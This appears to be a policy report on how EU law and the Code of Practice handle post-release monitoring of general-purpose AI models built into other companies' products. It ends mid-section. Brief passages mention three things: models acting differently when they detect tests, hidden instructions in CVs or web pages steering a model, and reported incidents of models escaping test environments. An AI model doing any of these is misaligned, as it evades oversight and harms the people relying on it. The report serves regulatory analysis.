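# Post-market monitoring of AI models in downstream products, and whether it can replace testing before release

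## How a released model reaches people through other companies' products

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, answering questions and producing code. A few companies develop the most capable models. Some people use these models in the developer's own products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Many others encounter them in other companies' products, such as a language-learning app, a meeting assistant or a hiring tool.

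A developer can test its model before release, but most of the other companies' products that will use it do not exist at that point. The developer can also keep gathering evidence after release, when those products exist and people already depend on them. Under EU law, developers of the most advanced models are expected to do both. How far the later evidence can replace the earlier tests depends on what happens to a model between its developer and the people it reaches.

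### From the model to the product

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes a supply chain of developers, hosts, application developers and users. The chain was short for Duolingo Max, a product that the language-learning company Duolingo built on GPT-4. OpenAI both developed the model and hosted it, which means that it ran the model and answered requests from other companies' software. Duolingo was the application developer, and learners were the users.

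Other chains involve more companies. Mistral developed Mistral Large, Microsoft hosts it on its Azure cloud service, and application developers access it there. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, so the traffic may not pass through a large host. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds to the chain people who are affected by a product they never use, such as job applicants whose CVs are scored by a recruiter's software.

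*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. That covers both OpenAI and Duolingo, so two more specific terms are needed. A model provider develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. A downstream provider builds a model into its own AI system or product. The model is usually someone else's, but the Act also counts a company that builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the finished product in its work, such as an employer with hiring software. An integration is a particular way of building a model into a product, with its tools, data, instructions, permissions and users.

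### What the downstream provider adds

Suppose a software company builds a hiring assistant on a general-purpose model. Its engineers write standing instructions that the model receives before every request, such as to rank the applicants, explain the ranking briefly, and give experience more weight than education. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites earlier research in which such instructions shaped the behaviour of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over several steps) as much as the underlying model did. It also cites a medical test in which five models gave less information about a clinical case when the question seemed to come from a patient rather than a physician.

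A product can also give the model tools, such as web search or access to a calendar. Tools extend what the model can do, sometimes unpredictably according to Stein and colleagues, and change what earlier test results mean. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) gives the example of a test of a model's memory for historical events, which stops measuring memory once the model can look the events up. An audit in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that search access affected models' output. It concluded that an organisation relying on tests of the model on its own cannot know whether the version its users get is as accurate, draws on the same sources or applies its safety mechanisms as consistently.

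The company also connects the model to data, including job descriptions, records of past hires and applicants' files. An applicant may be able to influence the ranking by hiding a sentence in their CV, because the model processes the CV alongside the company's instructions. The consequences of a mistake also depend on what the assistant is permitted to do. If it can only draft rejection letters, a mistake may take a recruiter a minute to fix, but if it can also send them, the same model's mistake reaches the applicant.

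A human check should reduce the danger, since a recruiter who actually reads each ranking before acting on it can catch errors. But *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of this year's international report on AI safety, describes early findings on "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's results without enough scrutiny, even against contrary evidence. A human check built into the product may therefore be much less effective in a busy office.

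Ordinary software, which engineers call a scaffold, connects these parts and decides what the model receives at each step. Gringras tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and then through three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored evaluations in all. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a task into pieces, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers.

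The cause was the splitting step, which dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so most copies of the model were answering a different kind of question from the one in the test. Pooling the models' results also hid large differences between them. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with map-reduce than without it, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

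In Gringras's experiment, the average effect did not predict how much, or in which direction, a given scaffold would change a given model's scores. This makes testing in advance harder, and Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration. The results do not prove that integration makes models less safe. Changing only the format of a question shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points, which Gringras attributes to measurement rather than to a change in the models' underlying safety. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

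### Where the model ends and the system begins

Evaluation researchers increasingly separate claims about a model from claims about a system that uses it. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) argues that a model's name is not enough to interpret a score, and that evaluators should also specify the tools, memory, instructions and permissions involved. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools. A model provider can follow that advice for its own products but not for the hiring assistant, because nobody has built it yet when the model is released. The provider can only build a stand-in, which may not resemble the real assistant closely enough.

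The boundary between a model and the rest of a system also matters legally, and people dispute where it lies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, Clearview replied that its recognition algorithm and its database were separate components, and that the algorithm was neutral. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. That outcome was mostly due to differences in privacy law, but the dispute shows why a company might care where the model ends.

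The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Downstream companies often also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning a model does not automatically give them all the obligations of a model provider.

### Testing before release and monitoring after it

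Anticipatory testing means evaluating a model before release in the kinds of integration its provider can foresee. For a model that will probably end up in hiring software, the provider might build a mock hiring assistant, feed it invented CVs and see whether the ranking changes with the applicant's name. This depends on foresight, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as still immature, particularly where a model's capabilities depend on prompting, tools and downstream systems. The method also depends on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

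Post-market monitoring means gathering information about a model from when its provider puts it on the market until the provider stops offering it there. If that information casts doubt on the original risk assessment, the provider can do a reassessment, which means repeating all or part of that assessment for a model already in use. American researchers more often use the term "post-deployment monitoring". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines it as any measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. This definition is about systems, but a model provider has to learn about one model across all the systems that contain it.

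Rao and colleagues want monitoring to complement testing before release. A more ambitious proposal is for monitoring to replace testing. A provider would release the model without testing some or all foreseeable integrations, watch the real ones, and reassess when something looks wrong. This is attractive because real integrations contain the instructions, data and users that testers have to guess at when they build a mock-up. But the evidence arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk, and it helps the model provider only if the provider receives it. Whether monitoring can defensibly replace testing therefore depends on how good the tests are, how much the provider can see, and how bad the first failure might be.

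### What EU law asks of each company

*Article 55* of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act uses that term for risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. Since 2 August 2025 these providers have had four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
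- to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, its placing on the market or its use
- to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

The phrase "post-market monitoring" comes from Recital 114, not Article 55. Recitals are part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which helps courts and officials interpret the Act but creates no duties by itself. Under Recital 114, providers should perform the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". They should also assess and mitigate risks continuously, and post-market monitoring is one example of how to do so. Because the recital introduces this continuous work with the words "in addition", it offers little support for releasing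 a model first and evaluating it later. However, neither the article nor the recital specifies how many integrations a provider must test before release, so there is still room to argue that monitoring could replace some of that testing.

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the current Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out specific measures for meeting Article 55 before and after release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list.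 Until a European harmonised standard exists, a provider that does not adhere to the Code must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance.

Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require measures against a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. The Office prefers to start with technical discussions.

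*Article 72* of the Act sets a more detailed monitoring duty, separate from the one for models, for providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. The company behind the hiring assistant would have to write a monitoring plan and systematically collect data on the product's performance throughout its lifetime, partly from the employers that use it. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, by the law firm DLA Piper, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the requirements on most systems in this category.

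The hiring company monitors whether one product still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, while the model provider monitors for systemic risk across every product that contains its model, including the many that are not high-risk and so fall outside Article 72. *Recital 155* gives the purpose of the hiring company's monitoring as improving the product and correcting faults in good time. The Act defines a "post-market monitoring system" only for providers of AI systems, so the model provider's monitoring has no definition in the Act. Article 72 does not require the hiring company to share its findings with the model provider, but the model provider does have to give documentation to companies building on its model. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers that documentation.

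### Three classes of information

Stein and colleagues sort the information a model provider could learn after release into three classes, which Stein and Dunlop had set out earlier the same year. The scheme was designed for governments, but it suits model providers just as well because it follows the supply chain and so shows who is likely to hold which information.

| Class | Examples | Who usually holds it | Evidence that draws on it |
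|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Number of users, use by industry or region | Model hosts | Providers' usage data |
| Application usage | Purpose of requests, tools in use, chat logs that users agree to share | Application developers | Usage data where the provider has access, reports from downstream providers and users |
| Impact and incident | Harms, near misses, misuse statistics | Often nobody in full; outside observation helps most | Reports from users and researchers, records of incidents |

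The scheme does not cover calculations or laboratory experiments, because neither requires a product on the market. They are relevant instead to how much a test can predict and how long a rare failure might take to appear.

A model provider that hosts its own model is well placed to collect integration and usage data, because it knows which companies send requests and how many. Its data on application usage is less complete. The requests pass through its servers, but Stein and colleagues note that users and application developers often expect privacy from the host. Even a provider that could read every request from the hiring assistant would not learn whether the recruiter followed the ranking. Information about impact is harder still to get, because it is held by the employer, the applicant or perhaps a journalist.

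For this reason, Stein and colleagues mainly emphasize connecting the classes. Nobody can learn much about a model from one applicant's complaint without tracing it to the product, instructions and model behind the decision, and finding out how many other applicants the same combination has ranked.

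## What the EU Code of Practice requires before and after release

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns the duties in Article 55 into ten commitments, each with numbered measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full English text and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties the chapter covers. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the objectives that open the whole Code, under which adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

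Signatories write two main documents. A Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across its models. In a Model Report, which usually covers a single model, the company explains to the AI Office why it considers that model's systemic risks acceptable. After release, the Code mostly requires signatories to check whether that explanation still holds and revise it if it does not.

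### The assessment before release

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. Measure 4.2 allows release only once the signatory has judged the risks acceptable, so a signatory cannot release a model and use its customers' experience as the first assessment.

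The provider has more freedom over what the assessment covers. It must always cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The provider must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. If a hiring assistant ranked applicants unfairly, that would count only if it met the Act's definition of a systemic risk. An attacker's ability to use the assistant to break into other companies' networks would be closer to the four named risks.

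The chapter applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, but under its second recital the assessment should still include the system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing power available to it in use, all "as reasonably foreseeable". The recital's reason is that these things can change how well safeguards work. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous answers in a chat window may do nothing about a harmful command that the model sends to another program. What is reasonably foreseeable does not depend on what one company happened to foresee, so a provider that failed to consider browser tools in 2026 could hardly argue that they were unforeseeable.

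Appendix 3.2 makes this more concrete for the tests themselves. It deals with elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do so that a test does not understate it. Evaluators must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. They must also match the "expected use context", for example by giving the model the same sort of scaffold and tools that it will have in products. Two kinds of integration inform that context:

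- integrations that someone has planned or considered for the model itself
- integrations already in use for similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model

The rule about similar models can require a provider to test for uses it hasn't planned, because a similar model can be a competitor's. The glossary's definition covers any general-purpose model that the provider assumes, from the information it has, to be materially similar. If the provider knows that dozens of products already let a rival's model operate a web browser, it has to test its own model with a browser unless it can rule that use out, which a company that sells a general-purpose model to almost anyone will rarely be able to do.

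Appendix 3.2 does not require a separate test for each product. The tests must match a context, but a single mock-up with a browser, a document store and a code editor might represent many products. Appendix 3.1 also requires external validity, which here means how well results from the mock-up predict behaviour in those products. The glossary suggests that a provider can demonstrate this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one, although documenting the differences does not remove them. Gringras found that the same scaffold lowered one model's score and raised another's, which suggests that a single mock-up could miss a good deal.

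Time also limits how many products a provider can test. Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and evaluation methods. Teams can run evaluations in parallel, but no provider could have enough skilled staff to spend a month on each of several thousand products.

Measure 7.3 requires the provider to explain in its Model Report its uncertainties and assumptions about how others will use the model and integrate it into AI systems. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margin, and to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". For instance, a provider might write that its judgement assumes a person approves every action the model takes on an external website. Such a statement is useful after release because someone can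 check it.

### What monitoring after release must include

Post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5 should mainly help the provider see whether a systemic risk might no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. A signatory must also use its best efforts to gather information for its Framework's forecasts of when its models will reach a higher level of risk.

The measure sets three requirements for how the provider goes about this:

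- It must gather information about the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its circumstances allow it to do, such as using a tool) or effects.
- It must take into account a list of eleven example methods.
- If it offers or uses AI systems built on its own model, it must monitor the model in those systems.

A provider's duty to monitor its own products is the firmest of these requirements. OpenAI has to monitor its models inside ChatGPT, for example, but the Code has no equivalent rule for Duolingo Max or the hiring assistant. The eleven monitoring methods are only examples, so a provider may consider all of them and use only four.

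| How the provider learns something | Example methods in Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Other people tell it | Feedback from end users; reporting channels, which may be anonymous; incident forms; bug bounties (payments for finding faults); frequent dialogue with affected stakeholders |
| It looks for itself | Watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media; privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata; collecting information on breaches of its use restrictions; monitoring things that outsiders cannot see, such as a model's hidden reasoning |
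| Other people study the model | Community evaluations and public leaderboards; support for scientific research by outsiders |

None of the eleven methods is to ask downstream providers what they have built. Logging probably comes closest, at least for a provider that hosts its own model. Measure 9.1 mentions downstream providers, but in connection with reports of serious incidents. Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the model in most cases, which is a separate source of evidence.

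Several parts of the chapter suggest that a provider must monitor its model in other companies' products as well as its own. The requirement to gather information about the model's affordances or effects is not limited to the provider's own products. Monitoring must also inform the decision about whether to update the Model Report, and one listed ground for an update is a material change in integrations. A provider that gathers no information about integrations cannot make that decision properly. Under the glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum, so monitoring its own products is only the minimum a provider must do.

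How far the duty extends beyond that depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. The Code does not specify what share of downstream use a provider must be able to observe, or list the facts it must collect about each large customer.

Measure 10.1 comes closest to such a list. A signatory must keep a detailed description of how AI systems integrate its model, including how the software components feed into one another, and give it to the AI Office on request. But the duty applies only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". A signatory could therefore describe its own products at length and provide nothing about a downstream product it has never heard of.

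Information flows more easily from model providers to downstream providers than the other way. Under the Transparency chapter in Zacherl's copy, a model provider normally has at most 14 days to answer a downstream provider that needs more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. No measure gives the model provider a matching right to an answer, and the Code could hardly create one, because it binds only its signatories. According to the Safety and Security chapter's fifth recital, cooperation with downstream providers may involve agreements to share information. A model provider that wants to know what its customers have built therefore has to require that information in its contracts or find out some other way.

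### When a provider has to reassess

Measure 1.2 provides for two levels of assessment after release. At the lower level, the provider assesses the model continuously. It runs light evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points it has set in its Framework, such as a date, a change in who has access or a new affordance. It also considers findings from monitoring and serious incidents. The light evaluations need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, so they need not match any real use context. Depending on the results, the provider widens or deepens the assessment, up to repeating the full process.

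Measure 7.6 determines when the full process is due again. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed in advance under Measure 7.2 has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training or access to additional tools.
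- The model's use or its integrations into AI systems have changed or will change materially.
- Serious incidents or near misses have involved the model or a similar one. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.
- Developments have undermined the external validity of the earlier tests, materially improved the best available methods, or otherwise suggested that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

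The ground about integrations brings downstream products within the provider's responsibilities, but it sets no threshold, and the glossary does not define "materially". A single small product will rarely change a judgement about large-scale risk. Five hundred small products that all add the same tool might, but none of the companies behind them would be able to notice the combined effect.

When a provider reassesses a model, it can keep the parts of its earlier work that are still appropriate. If the only change is that products now let the model operate a browser, the provider can probably keep its work on biological weapons but may need to repeat its work on cyberattacks.

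When the assessment must happen depends on who makes the change. If the provider deliberately changes its own model, perhaps by giving it a built-in browser tool, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. If a downstream provider adds the same tool, the model provider should complete its update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. The Code does not specify how long that is, although it sets a deadline of five business days for giving the AI Office an updated report and shorter deadlines for some incidents. Some difference is hard to avoid, because a provider cannot assess a change before learning of it. But the two browser tools may expose people to the same risk, even though only the model provider's own tool is assessed before release.

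There is also a regular check. If a model is among a provider's most capable on the market, the provider must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. Measure 7.6 allows three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The provider will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the provider has identified.

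The exception for unchanged models doesn't mention changes in use or integrations, which the measure lists separately among the grounds for an update. If customers moved a model from chatbots into industrial software, its provider could argue that the model itself was unchanged and skip the six-month report. The provider would still have to make an update under the general rule if it knew about the move and the change was material.

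### An example: a legal-research product

In a hypothetical case, a provider releases a model in February, and a legal-technology company uses it in a research product. When a lawyer types in a question, the model searches a database of judgments and drafts a memo. In June, the company gives the model control of a web browser. The model can now log in to court websites with the lawyer's password, download files and submit forms, without approval at each step. A web page could contain hidden instructions, like the CV in the hiring example, and the model might follow them while logged in as the lawyer.

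In February the provider knew that its customers wanted document search, so it tested for that. It also knew that products built on rival models could operate browsers, and it could not rule out that products built on its own model would do the same. Appendix 3.2 therefore required it to test the model with a browser, even though the legal company did not yet plan to use one. The provider built a mock website and had a person approve each action. The results were good, and the provider recorded in the Model Report its assumption that people would supervise browser use.

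The legal product makes that assumption false in June. If the provider listed unsupervised browser use among the conditions under which its justification would fail, one of the grounds in Measure 7.6 clearly applies. If not, the provider has to decide whether one company's new feature is a material change in the model's integrations or affordances. That probably depends on how many other products allow the same use, since a fault confined to one law product is unlikely to be a systemic risk.

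If the provider had tested unsupervised browsing in February and found the risks acceptable, the June change might not have undermined its Model Report. The provider could then have just added the product to its description of known integrations. A provider that tests little before release and records narrow assumptions should therefore expect to reopen its Model Report more often than one that tests broadly, as long as it notices when those assumptions no longer hold.

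How soon the provider responds also depends on when it finds out about the browser. If it reads the company's announcement on 10 June and starts testing at once, 20 business days of evaluation will last into early July, and it will still have to analyse the results and revise the report. Lawyers will have used the feature for at least a month by then. If the provider misses the announcement, its next chance to catch the change is the six-month update in August. But that update may not happen, because a provider that has not heard about the browser may believe that the model's affordances are unchanged and claim the exception, or it may be about to release a more capable model and have no update to make.

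If the provider finds the risks unacceptable after the reassessment, Measure 4.2 requires it to act, for instance by changing its licence to forbid unsupervised browsing, adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. If the provider had built the browser tool into the model itself, it would have had to do all of this work before any lawyer could use it.

### How one model's monitoring widens the next model's tests

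By November the provider in the example is preparing a successor to its model. The provider knows that the legal product already integrates a similar model with a browser, and it can hardly rule out the same use of the successor, because the legal company will probably switch to it. Under Appendix 3.2, unsupervised browsing is therefore part of the expected use context for the tests before release. At an earlier stage, Measure 2.1 requires the provider to consider monitoring information about similar models when it draws up its list of risks.

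Under the Code, good monitoring tends to add to testing before release, because each new kind of integration that a provider discovers becomes something to test in the next model. But such an integration may not be properly tested until that next model, after people have already used it with the earlier one. Tests on the earlier model may also be a poor guide to the new one, which could do things with the same browser that its predecessor could not.

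Experience with a released model can reduce later testing in one case. Under Appendix 2, a provider may treat a new model as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for a given risk if the new model's scores on suitable benchmarks are no more than negligibly higher and the provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model is then exempt from independent external evaluation for that risk. Normally the reference model must have gone through the full assessment. A model that was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without it if the provider has enough information about the model and no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

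For those older models, an uneventful record in use partly substitutes for an assessment. This is probably the closest the Code comes to letting observation replace testing, and it applies only to new models that are essentially no more capable than ones already in use. If evidence later gives the provider reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, the provider has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

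### Whether the Code rewards not looking

Several of these duties depend on what the provider knows. Appendix 3.2 covers integrations of similar models only if the provider knows of them. Measure 10.1 covers only what the provider is aware of, and the time allowed for an update under Measure 7.6 starts when the provider becomes aware of the grounds for it.

A provider can be better off not asking how customers use its model, as long as nothing goes visibly wrong. Suppose a provider has its business customers fill in a form about the tools they connect, and learns that forty products give the model unsupervised control of a browser. It now has forty integrations to describe, a possible reason to reassess the model, and more to test in its next one. A provider with an equally capable model but no form has none of this work.

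Measure 3.5 partly corrects this by making gathering information a duty in its own right. A provider that knew nothing about other companies' products because it never tried to find out could be in breach of Measure 3.5, even though it had no integrations to describe under Measure 10.1. Other duties do not depend on the provider's awareness of integrations. The Model Report must set out reasonably foreseeable conditions for failure and the provider's assumptions about integration, and the AI Office can question an assumption that rests on no evidence. A provider that ignored its customers' products could also face a fine for negligence, so ignorance is a weak defence.

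A provider can still monitor in ways that are unlikely to reveal much about integrations. It could collect feedback from end users, run a bug bounty and support a public leaderboard, and never learn that the legal product had stopped waiting for approval. Measure 3.5 lists all three methods, so the AI Office would have some difficulty calling them inappropriate. The measure therefore removes most of the incentive to skip monitoring but leaves much of the incentive to choose uninformative methods.

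A provider may have good reason not to read its customers' requests. Lawyers' research is confidential, for example, and a law firm may refuse to use a product if the model provider can read its requests. Many providers also want to know what their customers build, for ordinary commercial reasons. A short description of each large customer's tools and permissions would reveal much less than the requests themselves, and might be enough to show that the model had gained access to a browser. The AI Office could treat these descriptions as part of appropriate monitoring without rewriting the Code, because the chapter's ninth recital provides for interpretation in line with the Office's guidance.

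### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026 the AI Office could engage with providers only informally. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began in 2025. Shortly before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the Office's first choices would affect whether providers treated the Code as a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture.

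*Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission request the documentation providers must draw up and any further information it needs to assess compliance. A request could cover the description of integrations under Measure 10.1 and what the provider did to find them. *Article 101* caps fines for intentional or negligent infringements at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider that fails to comply with a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

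Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only where an evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Its separate power to request measures for compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, but not to Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a provider's only failing were weak monitoring, the Commission would therefore probably rely on a fine or the threat of one. Where there is a systemic risk to address, the provider may also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

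The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation and reports that the Commission did not name the recipients.

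The Commission's questions to AI developers about their safety practices covered monitoring from the start. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission was interested in how companies monitor the use of a model after its public release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

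In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

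Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. Relying on declarations is a particular problem for monitoring downstream products, because the AI Office will often know even less about those products than the model provider does.

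The Office has some sources of its own. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool for whistleblowers and a channel through which downstream providers can report alleged infringements by their model providers. An employee who thought a model provider was deliberately avoiding information about its customers could report this through the whistleblower tool. The channel for downstream providers is less likely to reveal a risky integration, since the legal-technology company has little reason to complain to the Office about its own new feature.

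*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research activities and both companies' models were being tested at the time. For the same reason, the cases may do little to clarify how closely a provider must monitor its model in products that other companies build.

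## What developers' own policies promise about monitoring and reassessment

Each signatory to the Code writes its own Framework, including many of the details of when to reassess a released model. Several companies had published such policies before the Code existed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have since published one.

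Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make detailed promises about testing but much vaguer ones about monitoring. They mostly promise to reassess a model when they have changed it themselves, and promise much less for cases where a customer starts using it differently.

### Voluntary policies and compliance documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy and a separate document about their legal duties. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It sets thresholds for three dangers: chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. On its transparency page, Anthropic calls it the company's compliance framework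 for California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI's July account of how it follows the Code, mentions no revision of the policy since the 2025 one. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, addresses its legal duties. It is a public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires.

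The two OpenAI documents set very different thresholds for harm. The voluntary policy covers disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The compliance document includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Harm from an unfair hiring assistant would fall well outside both.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, uses the Code's term "post-market monitoring". The framework covers misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, as well as misaligned models and automated AI research.

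Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists several other companies' policies alongside the Code, including Meta's Frontier AI Framework of July 2025 and xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It lists none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, so it has duties after release whatever its own framework says. Meta has not signed the Code, so outsiders can rely only on the company's framework and the general wording of Article 55.

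### What the companies collect after release

Anthropic describes its monitoring most fully on its transparency page. It updates its usage policy and its classifiers, which are automated filters for harmful requests and answers, based on how people use its models. It also runs bug bounties and provides a form for reporting security vulnerabilities and an email address for users' safety concerns. Its voluntary policy adds threat intelligence, which helps Anthropic judge how easily people can get around a model's safeguards.

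OpenAI writes in its compliance document that it may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, or by reviewing activity on and off its platform. Human reviewers and investigators also help it decide whether a released model needs more safeguards. Google DeepMind writes that it strives to learn from its post-market monitoring but does not list the methods.

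Most of the methods the companies name are designed to find people misusing a model. A classifier may catch someone asking for help with a nerve agent, but it is not built to flag a lawyer's request to download a judgment, even if the legal-research product has just stopped asking for approval before each step. To notice that change, the provider needs information about how the product works, and none of these companies commits to collecting it routinely.

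Two of Anthropic's reviews come close to covering the products that other companies build on Claude. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships for consistency with that policy. This could alert the company to a large customer's plans before the product launches, though the policy does not specify what the officer should ask. Anthropic also checks the safety, security and compatibility of the outside tools in its directory of connections for Claude. These are tools that other companies offer to Claude's users, not products they build on Claude.

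OpenAI's July account mostly covers what the company gives its customers, including model documentation, safety information and usage policies. It describes no process for finding out what those customers have built. OpenAI's help page, *EU AI Act*, adds that customers and developers are responsible for assessing and meeting their own legal obligations. That is correct, but OpenAI also has its own obligation to monitor systemic risk, which it can't delegate to a customer who sees only one product.

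METR (2025) wrote an example framework based on the Code, with a separate section on post-market monitoring that covers monitoring methods and independent evaluators. None of the companies' four texts has an equivalent section or describes the free access for independent evaluators that the Code requires in most cases, although Anthropic offers some researchers free credits.

### What prompts a company to look again

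The table compares the three voluntary policies and OpenAI's compliance document.

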